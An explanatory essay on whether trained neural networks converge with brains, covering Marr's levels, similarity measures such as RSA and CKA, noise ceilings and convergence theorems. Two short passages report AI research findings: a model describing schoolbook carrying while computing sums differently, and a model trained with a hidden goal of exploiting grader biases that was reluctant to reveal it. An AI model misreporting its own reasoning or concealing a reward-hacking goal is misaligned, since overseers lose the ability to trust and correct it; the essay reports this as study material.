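# Do Trained Neural Networks Converge on Brain-Like Mechanisms?

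## What it means for a network and a brain to work the same way

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Engineers train these networks on tasks that people and other animals also perform, such as recognising objects or making sense of sentences. Since the early 2010s, neuroscientists have found that activity inside some trained networks resembles activity in brains doing the same task, even though the engineers were not trying to copy a brain. Some researchers conclude that hard problems have few good solutions, and that evolution and training both arrive at them. Others think the resemblance shows much less. The disagreement matters for AI safety because much of what people expect of an AI system, such as how it will generalise or what will motivate it, is based on human behaviour.

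Whether a network and a brain work the same way depends largely on what "the same way" means. Producing the same outputs may not be enough. Few people would say that a pocket calculator and an accountant work alike, even though they agree on every sum.

### Networks and training

The idea of an artificial network dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not, and argued that a network of such devices could calculate (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). The units in most modern networks output a graded number instead. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit that uses the ReLU has two inputs,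 with weights of 0.5 and −3, and a constant of 1. Inputs of 2 and 0 give a sum of 2, so the unit outputs 2, while inputs of 2 and 1 give a sum of −1, so it outputs 0.

Engineers stack units in layers. The first layer receives the pixels of an image, or numbers that stand for words, and each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it. Layer ℓ computes h(ℓ) = φ(W(ℓ)·h(ℓ−1) + b(ℓ)), where h(ℓ−1) is the list of outputs from the previous layer, W(ℓ) holds the weights, b(ℓ) holds the constants and φ is the function each unit applies last. A layer's representation of an input is the list of outputs it produces for that input.

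A training program sets a network's weights, which number in the billions in a large model. Developers choose a training objective, a formula that scores the network's outputs. The score might depend on the probability that a vision network gives to a photograph's correct label, or that a language model gives to the word that comes next. The program usually starts from random weights. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the score, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats these two steps a very large number of times. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of this process but not the resulting behaviour, and that the process produces a web of connections that no human can easily read.

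A typical training objective scores a network's outputs and does not specify how the network computes them, so any two sets of weights that give the same outputs get the same score. Some differences between such networks are trivial. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, does not change the outputs. Other differences may matter a great deal, such as whether a network recognizes a boat in a photograph by the shape of the hull or by the water around it. If every boat in the training set is on water, both methods could score equally well.

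### The brain's side of the comparison

Most of the comparisons involve one of two brain systems. One is the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition in primates. Signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex, V1, and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, IT. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular angles in a small patch of the scene. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes how neurons in V4 respond to the curve of an object's boundary, while parts of IT combine information over larger regions and respond to more complex shapes. At the end of the chain, activity depends strongly on which object is in view and much less on its position, size, pose or background. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* treats this as a key to how monkeys and humans recognise objects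 shown for less than a tenth of a second.

The evidence for IT's role in recognition is causal as well as correlational. *Object recognition in primates* cites experiments in which large lesions to IT on both sides of a monkey's brain, or direct manipulation of IT activity, made the animal worse at telling similar objects apart. The order of stages is less certain, at least in people. Most of the evidence for it comes from other primates, and according to *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, researchers still dispute whether human recognition proceeds in a hierarchy beyond the earliest visual areas. This dispute matters when matching a network's layers to stages in the brain.

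The language network is a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that are active when people understand or produce language. Their location varies from person to person, so researchers find them by comparing each person's brain responses to sentences with their responses to lists of made-up words. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, ran this comparison on 52 people under six conditions, from near-passive reading to answering questions about the content. In each person, the comparison identified the same areas under every condition, so the language network is a fairly stable target for a model to predict.

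How closely researchers can compare a network with these areas depends on how they record the brain's activity. Electrodes detect the electrical spikes of individual neurons. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a new probe for monkeys that recorded 446 neurons at once in the visual cortex, and 3,029 in a single session by switching between recording sites along the probe. Electrodes show precisely where and when neurons fire, but they sample only a tiny part of the tissue, and researchers do most of this work in animals because the probe has to enter the brain.

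Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery, but in limited detail. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing about a million brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* In the study by Gao and colleagues, each voxel measured about 2 by 2 by 4 millimetres and the scanner took a picture every two seconds. The words appeared every 0.4 seconds, so five appeared between one picture and the next.

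A further complication is that the blood signal in fMRI often follows neural firing but does not measure it. Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer (2022), in *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*, review experiments in which the signal from human V1 rose in proportion to the firing rates that others had measured in monkeys. But Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can’t Do with fMRI*, points to cases where the signal stayed strong although the neurons had stopped spiking, and warns that it may not distinguish excitation from inhibition. A network that predicts a voxel well has matched a delayed signal pooled over many cells, and quite different arrangements of those cells could produce the same signal. Vision researchers can check their results against single neurons in monkeys, but there is no comparable animal for language, so comparisons there rely heavily on fMRI.

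### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for distinguishing the ways two systems can be alike comes from the vision scientist David Marr. His book *Vision* (1982) argues that any machine that processes information has to be understood at three levels, and uses a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level is what problem the machine solves, and why that one. The register adds because the rules shoppers expect of a bill (the order of the goods makes no difference, a returned item cancels out) define addition. The middle level is how the machine represents numbers and what procedure, or algorithm, it applies to them, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register on entirely different hardware.

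Two people can add 36 and 59 in different ways. One writes the numbers in a column, adds 6 and 9, puts down the 5 and carries the 1. The other rounds 59 up to 60, gets 96 and takes away 1. Both get 95, solving the same problem with the same kind of brain but different algorithms. Correct answers, however many, can't show which algorithm each person used, but mistakes might. Forgetting to carry gives 85, and forgetting to take away the 1 gives 96.

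In 1976, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes to see depth. Perceptual experiments convinced them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they published another that fitted the evidence better. Their theory of the problem stayed the same. Marr concluded that the levels are coupled "only loosely", with a wide choice at each.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a third way of adding 36 and 59, found in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path computes a rough total while a parallel path works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, however, the model describes carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic. Their tracing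 method captures only a fraction of the computation. The case also doesn't establish that the model's method is unlike a human's, since a person adding in their head may well estimate the total and check the last digit too. It does show that a model can give an answer and an explanation that both look human without using the schoolbook steps.

Marr's scheme fits networks imperfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they blur the line between algorithm and implementation. A network's weights are both its program and its wiring. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that, without some interpretation, the only algorithm we can give for a network is its entire calculation from input to output. At that level of detail, no network matches a brain, or even another network with different weights. But a description as coarse as "it recognises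 objects" fits every system that succeeds at the task. A claim that two systems share an algorithm therefore needs a description between these extremes, and people can reasonably disagree about how detailed it should be.

### Four things that could converge

The most visible similarity between a network and a brain would be in their outputs, such as the labels, sentences or choices they produce. Shared mistakes are better evidence that the two work the same way than shared successes, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Even so, matching outputs may mean only that two systems have learned the same problem. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes this point about human thought, which may closely approximate a system of symbols and rules while running on mechanisms more like those of an artificial network.

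Two systems could also converge on representations, the patterns of activity with which they respond to inputs. Both might respond to a dog and a wolf with similar patterns, and to a car with a very different one. Marr used "representation" a little differently, for a scheme of notation such as decimal or binary. Both schemes can express the same number, but a power of ten is easy to spot in decimal and a power of two in binary. Patterns of activity likewise make some information easier to use, which affects what a system is likely to do next.

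An algorithm, or mechanism, is the sequence of internal steps that turns an input into an output. The two people adding 36 and 59 both use decimal numerals, so they share a representation but use different mechanisms.

A system's goals, meaning the ends its behaviour serves, are also distinct. Systems with different goals can behave identically, just as an honest cashier and one who is honest only when watched act the same while the manager is watching. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the automatic graders used in training. The model was reluctant to disclose this goal when asked, but the researchers found internal features related to it.

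A network can resemble a brain in its outputs, representations, algorithms or goals, and evidence about one of these does not settle the others. Error patterns are evidence about outputs and give hints about algorithms. Neural recordings are mainly evidence about representations, and experiments that alter a network's internal steps are evidence about algorithms. Goals are the hardest to infer from any of these methods. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) describes an ambitious standard, the "NeuroAI Turing Test", which a model passes if its behaviour and representations differ from a brain's by no more than one individual's differ from another's. This sensibly avoids requiring a network to be more like a brain than brains are like each other, but it does not directly test algorithms or goals.

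### Three positions

Some researchers expect convergence. Yamins and Nayebi call convergent evolution between artificial and biological networks "probably inevitable" when the task is hard enough. They develop an earlier argument by Yamins and the philosopher Rosa Cao that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Martin Schrimpf, who created Brain-Score, a public benchmark for testing models against brain and behavioural data, is also optimistic. He says in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain* that models of vision and language keep approaching the best score the data allow. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends the idea beyond brains, claiming that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

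Others think that networks reach the same competence in different ways from brains. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) accept that networks trained to recognise objects had early success in predicting the responses of IT neurons. But they argue that progress has since stalled or reversed, and that the most accurate vision networks rely on features that people do not use. They also cite Shimon Ullman and colleagues, who found early signs of such differences. Linsley and colleagues believe that training on more biologically realistic data could make vision networks more brain-like again.

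A third camp doubts that current measures can settle the question. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that predicting neural responses, as models do on Brain-Score, cannot replace finding out what causes them, and that the usual tools for finding causes can also mislead. Yamins and Nayebi, from the first camp, share some of this worry. They grant that it is not obvious how far a correlation between model and brain supports an inference to convergent evolution, and they seek a mathematical argument partly for that reason. In 1982, Marr similarly urged "extreme caution" about inferring algorithms from neural recordings, particularly before one has a clear idea of what the neurons need to compute.

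## How similarity between two systems is measured

Most of the evidence on whether networks resemble brains comes as a score, and different ways of calculating the score can lead to opposite conclusions. All of these methods use the responses of a network and a brain to the same images or sentences. Researchers record the network's responses in a table X and the brain's in a table Y. Both tables have a row for each image or sentence. X has a column for each unit in the network, and Y has a column for each neuron or voxel.

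Both systems are shown the same images, so the rows of their response matrices match, but the columns, which represent units or neurons, don't. A network layer may have thousands of units and a recording only a few hundred neurons, and nobody knows which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) sorts the common measures by how they deal with this mismatch. Some fit a mapping from one system's columns to the other's. Others compare which images produce similar responses within each system, without matching columns.

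A toy example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose systems A and B each have two units and respond to four pictures as follows.

| Picture | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Wolf | 4 | −3 | 3 | −4 |
| Car | −4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Truck | −4 | −3 | −3 | −4 |

In both systems, unit 1 separates animals from vehicles and unit 2 separates the smaller of each pair from the larger. But category affects A's activity more, and size affects B's more.

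### Linear encoding models

An encoding model predicts each neuron or voxel as a weighted sum of the network's units. The usual way to choose the weights is ridge regression, which finds the table of weights β that minimises

‖Y − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖².

The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Networks often have more units than there are images in the experiment, so without a penalty the regression could fit the responses to those images perfectly and still predict responses to new ones badly. For the same reason, researchers fit the weights on some of the images and test them on the rest. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on these held-out images.

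*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) uses a typical procedure. It splits the data into five parts, fits the weights on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until it has predicted every part. It averages the correlations over all voxels, then over the five rounds.

In the toy case, B's unit 1 is always three quarters of A's, and B's unit 2 is always four thirds of A's. An unpenalised regression fitted to any three of the pictures therefore predicts the fourth exactly, so the encoding score is a perfect 1.

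Each picture can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the cloud of points mixes the units together, and stretching it makes some differences between pictures larger than others. Neither changes how well an unpenalised regression can predict the brain's responses, because the weights can undo both. The ridge penalty makes stretching matter somewhat, since a direction in which the activity hardly varies needs large weights, which the penalty discourages. An encoding model also doesn't measure how much of the network's activity has no counterpart in the brain, so a network could predict every neuron even if most of its activity were unrelated to those neurons.

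### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitting. It starts by calculating, within each system, the distance between the responses to every pair of images. A common choice of distance is one minus the correlation between the two rows, but the ordinary straight-line distance also works. The RSA score is the correlation between the two systems' lists of distances:

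RSA = corr(dₓ(i, j), dᵧ(i, j)), taken over all pairs of images i and j.

Measured in a straight line, the dog in A is 6 from the wolf, 8 from the car and 10 from the truck. In B, those distances are 8, 6 and 10. In both, the three pairs without the dog have the same distances in reverse order, so the list for all six pairs is 6, 8, 10, 10, 8, 6 in A and 8, 6, 10, 10, 6, 8 in B. The correlation between the two lists is 0.5.

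RSA with straight-line distances is unaffected by rotation, because rotating a set of points doesn't change the distances between them. It is also unaffected by overall scale, since doubling every distance doesn't change the correlation. Unlike an unpenalised regression, it is sensitive to stretching one direction more than another. Some researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead of their values, so only the order of the distances matters.

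### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities instead of distances. The standard linear version first subtracts each unit's average over the images. Then, for each pair of images, it multiplies the two responses unit by unit and adds up the products. This gives a table K = XXᵀ for one system and L = YYᵀ for the other, and

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

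The dog's row in A's table is 25 (with itself), 7 (wolf), −7 (car) and −25 (truck). In B's table it is 25, −7, 7 and −25. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 625 − 49 − 49 + 625 = 1,152, and the squares of the entries in either row add up to 1,348. The other three rows give the same totals, so CKA is 1,152/1,348, or about 0.85. The dog's entries for the wolf and the car have opposite signs in the two tables, but they are small, so the large entries mostly determine the score.

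The gap between 0.5 and 0.85 comes more from convention than from any fundamental difference between the measures. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams of the Flatiron Institute notes that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step.

Like RSA, CKA is unaffected by rotation and overall scale. Directions along which activity varies little also have almost no effect on the score, because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose that 90% of the variance in a brain area lies along one direction and 10% along another. A network that reproduced the first direction exactly and lacked the second would still score 0.99, even if the second carried the information the animal needed.

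This problem also occurs in practice. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to raise its similarity score against recordings from monkeys. In one set of recordings, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a pattern. The adjusted noise reached a near-perfect CKA score while a decoder still identified the monkey's current task less accurately from the noise than from the real neurons. Unpenalised regression without held-out data had the same problem.

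### Mutual nearest neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), the paper behind the claim that networks are converging on one model of reality, relies on a more local measure. For each image i, one lists the k images closest to it in each system, Nₓ(i) and Nᵧ(i), and counts how many appear on both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share:

(1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k, where n is the number of images.

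With k = 1, the toy systems score 0. The dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in A and the car in B, and the other three pictures also have different nearest neighbours in the two systems. This measure ignores exact distances and everything beyond the nearest k images, so two systems could agree on every small cluster of images but arrange the clusters quite differently.

The scores tend to look low, but so does chance. With 1,000 images and k = 10, two unrelated systems would share about 1% of neighbours, so a score of 0.1 would be ten times the chance level. (For some measures, chance scores also grow with the width and depth of the networks.)

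The same pair of systems has now scored 1, 0.5, 0.85 and 0, all calculated correctly. A and B contain the same information, which is what an encoding model tests, but they organise it differently, and that could affect what they do. If each system applied a new label to whichever picture it represented most like the dog, A would label the wolf and B the car. Williams draws the same distinction between prediction and geometry, and considers both legitimate but thinks it is a mistake to confuse them.

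### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of a neuron could not predict its recordings perfectly, because the neuron responds a little differently each time the same image appears. Researchers therefore repeat images to estimate the best score any model could get, known as the noise ceiling.

Suppose the average responses from two sets of repeats correlate at 0.49. If the noise in the two sets is unrelated, the correlation must come from the signal, the part of the response that depends on the image. The signal then makes up 49% of the variance in each set. A perfect model would output only the signal, so its correlation with one set of recordings would be the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the recordings, which is √0.49, or 0.7.

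If the ceiling is 0.7, a model with a raw correlation of 0.42 reaches 0.42/0.7 = 0.6 of it. Squaring 0.6 gives 0.36, so the model accounts for 36% of the variance that any model could explain. It accounts for about 18% of the total variance, including noise (0.42²). A paper could correctly report this result as 0.42, 0.6, 36% or 18%, so readers comparing papers need to know which measure each one uses.

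Low ceilings need particular care. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* divides its correlations by an estimated ceiling of 0.32, which would turn a raw 0.16 into 0.5. If the true ceiling were 0.27, the corrected score would be 0.59, and if it were 0.37, the score would be 0.43. (Some researchers use how well one brain predicts another as the reference instead.)

The ceiling corrects for the amount of noise, but it doesn't show which part of the signal a model has captured. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) examined this using fMRI recordings from eight people who saw the same 515 photographs several times. They identified the response patterns across voxels that recurred reliably when a photograph was repeated, then checked which of these patterns each network's predictions recovered. In some cases, a trained network and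 one with random weights predicted the voxels about equally well but recovered different patterns. Two models that each explain 36% of the explainable variance may therefore be explaining different parts of it.

### Different measures, different winners

The measures disagree about real systems as well as toy ones. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people watching three-second videos. With linear encoding, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did. With RSA, the models showed no sign of having reached that level. Someone who saw only the encoding scores might think visual cortex was almost fully modelled.

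Höfling and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ansh Soni and colleagues among the work showing that different measures rank the same models inconsistently. Yamins and Nayebi list a new version, posted in July 2026, whose title still states that conclusions about alignment depend strongly on the measure.

Cloos and colleagues found a similar problem outside the visual system. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, on the colour-or-motion task and compared them with neurons in two areas of monkeys' frontal lobes. The choice of measure affected which networks appeared most like the brain, and even whether they beat simple baselines made by modifying the recordings. There was also no single score that always indicated a good match. For one set of recordings, the score at which synthetic data carried most of the task information ranged from below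 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

The choice of measure may also affect whether better networks appear more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that Brain-Score, which uses regression, rose with image classification accuracy before levelling off, while a study using RSA found that more complex models matched neural activity less well. These studies also differed in other ways, so the choice of measure may not fully explain their different results.

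Combining scores still requires a choice of method. Brain-Score takes a simple average over its benchmarks, so the benchmarks on which models differ most affect the ranking most. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) shows that other ways of combining the scores can change the conclusions.

Some findings hold across different measures of similarity. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that the parts of a network's activity that recur across many networks are also the parts most similar to human visual cortex. The result was much the same with ridge regression, unpenalised regression and strict one-to-one matching. These methods allow very different amounts of fitting, so a finding that holds across them is more trustworthy than one that depends on a single measure.

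### Does regression reward sheer variety?

A deeper objection to encoding models is that regression may favour networks with many different features, wherever those features come from. A regression can use the helpful features and give the rest weights near zero, so the more varied the features are, the more likely it is that some combination will fit the brain data.

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found a pattern that fits this worry. They measured each layer's effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activity varies:

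ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Here λᵢ is the variance along the layer's i-th principal component. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activity varies along them. Three units have an ED of 3 if they vary equally and independently, and an ED close to 1 if they rise and fall together. Across 568 layers, mostly from one family of networks, layers with a higher ED tended to predict the responses of neurons in monkey IT better. This correlation also appeared among untrained networks and among layers with the same number of units.

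Elmoznino and Bonner's simulations suggest that a network with one dimension can predict brain activity only if that dimension is exactly the right one, while a network with many dimensions needs only a partial overlap. They say high-dimensional networks should therefore generally do better, even if the brain's own activity is low-dimensional. So a high brain score might show that a network has a rich set of features without showing that those features are the brain's.

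Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* that the field never settled what makes a good model of the brain, but adopted predictive accuracy as a proxy and then optimised for it. In their view, much of what researchers have learned from linear regression scores is about the regression method rather than the brain.

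Elmoznino and Bonner don't treat the effect as a mere artefact, because they also saw it with RSA, which involves no fitting, and because the high-dimensional networks were better at learning new categories of object. The effect isn't simply a matter of size either, since *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) found no significant link between the number of features in a layer and its score on IT.

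Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* that the error of an encoding model splits into a sum, Σ WᵢEᵢ, with one term for each of the network's components. Wᵢ is the share of the brain's response that lies along component i, so it measures alignment. Eᵢ is the fraction of that share that the regression fails to predict. Eᵢ depends on the components' variances λ, the regression penalty and the number of training images, but not on the brain. If dimensionality alone determined how well a network predicts the brain, the Eᵢ terms would explain why some networks do better than others.

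In practice, the alignment terms often mattered more. Canatar and colleagues combined the variances of a trained network with the alignments of an untrained one, and vice versa. The trained alignments gave low errors in IT with either set of variances. Across the 32 networks they studied, ED alone predicted error poorly. This may not contradict Elmoznino and Bonner, because the 32 networks included several kinds of architecture and Elmoznino and Bonner warn against comparing ED across architectures.

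I find it hard to read these results as saying that a high score needs nothing but variety.

A milder objection remains, which is that networks with quite different geometry can get the same score. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this by using 20 vision models to simulate human judgements, fitting all 20 to each simulated set, and checking whether the model that had produced the data scored highest. That model scored highest less than 80% of the time, and the mistakes were partly linked to effective dimensionality. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) suggests making the fit less flexible by allowing only the kinds of mapping needed to match one animal's brain to another's.

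### When different features give the same distances

RSA avoids the problem of flexible fitting, but it can give a high score to two systems that have no features in common. Suppose one system responds only to how shiny an object is and another only to its shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and round, and dogs are neither. On pictures of these objects, both systems would put balloons close to bulbs and far from dogs, so their RSA score would be high.

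In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another on copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. The second network classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance without the pixel. The researchers had placed the pixels so that categories the first network represented as far apart also had pixels far apart in the image. On the altered photographs, the similarity score between the two networks was almost as high as between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's representations.

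They then repeated the experiment with recordings from monkey IT, using a small patch instead of the pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched IT as well as one trained on ordinary images did. This case is rather contrived, since the patch positions copied the distances in the monkeys' own recordings and the monkeys had never seen the patches. A further experiment with human IT is harder to dismiss, because the pixel positions followed only the natural grouping of the categories, with faces near bodies and both far from inanimate objects. The network again matched the brain as well as a normal one did. Real features such as colour and texture may well follow the same grouping.

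Dujmović and colleagues accept that they have not shown such confounds explain any published result, and they don't want researchers to abandon RSA. Its defenders see it as a strength that RSA ignores which neurons carry the information. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen argue that what later stages can read from a brain area depends instead on its representational geometry. Some philosophers would go further and say that a representation is simply a pattern of similarities. On this view, the patch network does represent the pictures as IT does, but only for a particular set of images, because the match disappears when the patches are removed.

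None of the four measures identifies the features that two systems share. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, 2026) looked for shared features directly, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into parts that people can often interpret. They found that the parts did not reliably match even when one system's activity could be translated into the other's.

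Encoding models can also rely on the wrong features. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined the recordings that Brain-Score uses for IT, which were made while monkeys viewed objects against unrelated natural backgrounds. Much of the networks' success at predicting the neurons' responses came from the backgrounds.

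## Theoretical reasons to expect one solution or many

A network and a brain may score as highly similar because their task has only one good solution, in which case other capable systems should find it too. The task may also have many good solutions, with the similarity coming from something else the two systems share, such as their data. A high score doesn't show which explanation is right, and several groups have tried to settle the question by argument or proof.

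### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, compare telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background with sorting photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories. A huge variety of networks can do the first task, but far fewer can do the second. A network that succeeds at the second is therefore more likely to resemble the primate visual system, which also recognises objects in real scenes. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the set of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

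They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. The harder task therefore has no more solutions than the easier one. They call this principle a tautology but think it still has practical consequences. Neuroscientists often simplify a task to study it thoroughly, but a simplified task may have many different solutions, so a model that performs it as well as the animal may work quite differently from the animal's brain.

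A task with fewer solutions does not necessarily have more similar ones. For example, any number from −2 to 2 solves x² ≤ 4, but only −2 and 2 solve x² = 4. The second problem is harder by Cao and Yamins's definition, yet its two solutions are as far apart as any two solutions to the first. To rule out such cases, their argument must assume that hard tasks demand particular parts in a particular arrangement, as swimming seems to when separate lineages evolve similar fins. They also point out that researchers tried many unsuccessful designs for object recognition before finding some that worked. This is decent evidence that good solutions are hard to find, but weaker evidence that they are all alike, since engineers who find a working design tend to build on it instead of looking for a different one. Cao and Yamins present the principle as a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique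 solution.

### What "Contravariance Theory" proves

Yamins and Nayebi try to state the principle mathematically. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one layer's activity into the other's, which is roughly what an encoding model tests. Strong alignment seems much stricter: the layers' individual units must match one to one, apart from scale. The first theorem shows that, on hard enough tasks, weak alignment at two successive layers guarantees strong alignment.

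The reason is that the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, puts a bend in each unit's output. Suppose a layer of network A has two units, whose sums before the ReLU are p and q, and the matching layer of network B has units with sums p + q and p − q. A linear map converts one pair into the other, so the layers are weakly aligned. After the ReLU, A's outputs bend where p or q crosses zero, while B's bend where p = −q or p = q. The next layer can rescale these bends but can't move them, so the networks will no longer be weakly aligned at that layer. If networks are weakly aligned at both layers, their bends must coincide, and so must their units.

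This argument applies only to units that the network really uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if some inputs fall on each side of its bend and the next layer gives its output a weight other than zero. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's hardness at a given layer by m, the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can get its error below a chosen level. If the layer has d units, then

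share of units that match ≥ m / d.

If a task forces a network to use 800 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 80% of the layer's units are guaranteed to match. The guaranteed share falls to 5% if the task requires only 50 units.

A second set of results, the "zippering" theorems, requires weak alignment only at the last layer compared. If each earlier layer is minimal, which means roughly that its units do distinct jobs, strong alignment spreads backwards from layer to layer. One obstacle is that several layers can each change their input yet together return the original. Two otherwise identical networks with such a block at different depths would have the same outputs but mismatched layers. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, in minimal networks, such exceptions are either impossible or have zero probability of arising from randomly chosen weights. Training doesn't choose weights at random, and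 although they see no reason why it should favour the exceptions, they leave the question open.

Real networks never agree perfectly, so the theorem also has an approximate version, in which the mismatch at the last layer can grow by some factor at each step backwards. If that factor were 2 at every layer, ten layers would multiply the squared mismatch by 2²⁰, or about a million, and the theorem would guarantee nothing unless the networks' last layers were almost identical. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the factors for any real architecture, so nobody knows yet how much the approximate version guarantees in practice.

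The conclusions also depend on the measure and on the part of the network. Two networks with the same kinds of unit can get a low RSA score if one contains many copies of some units, because the copies change the distances between its responses to different inputs. In transformers, the design behind most large language models, individual units should match across networks inside the blocks that process information, but not necessarily in the residual stream, the running total that passes from one block to the next.

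These results are harder to apply to brains. The main theorems cover units that use the ReLU or a smooth version of it, and a spiking neuron uses neither. They also require both systems to be minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy, but a brain that kept spare neurons in case of damage would not be minimal. The claim that convergent evolution is "probably inevitable" is best read as applying to systems that meet these conditions, and it is still unknown whether brains do.

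### When equal outputs force equal representations

The zippering theorems start from two networks whose last layers already agree up to a linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show when equal outputs guarantee this. Their result covers any model that calculates the probability of an output y for an input x as

P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

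where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the last layer's representation, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of M weights for the output y. Ordinary image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The proof starts by dividing the probability of "cat" by that of "dog", which removes the sum. Taking the logarithm then leaves f(x)·(g(cat) − g(dog)). If two networks always give the same probabilities, this quantity must be the same in both, which gives one linear equation relating their representations. Other pairs of outputs give further equations. With M independent equations, the second network's representation determines the first's, and f₁(x) = A f₂(x), where A is a table of numbers that is the same for every input. This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has enough, since it chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words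 and parts of words) and its representations have far fewer dimensions.

In practice, two networks never give exactly the same probabilities, and the guarantee doesn't hold when the probabilities differ even slightly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models in which the representations form one cluster per label, but the clusters are in a different order in each model. They then lengthened the label weights g(y), which makes both models more confident. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' outputs, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, and the mean canonical correlation between their representations, which would be 1 if a linear map related the two sets.

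| Length of label weights | KL divergence between outputs | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The models' outputs became almost identical, but their representations stayed unrelated. This is possible because the KL divergence gives little weight to outcomes that both models assign very low probability. Two networks may both label a photograph "cat" but differ on whether "chair" or "spaceship" is less likely. That difference barely affects the training loss, but the proof by Roeder and colleagues relies on the ratios between such small probabilities.

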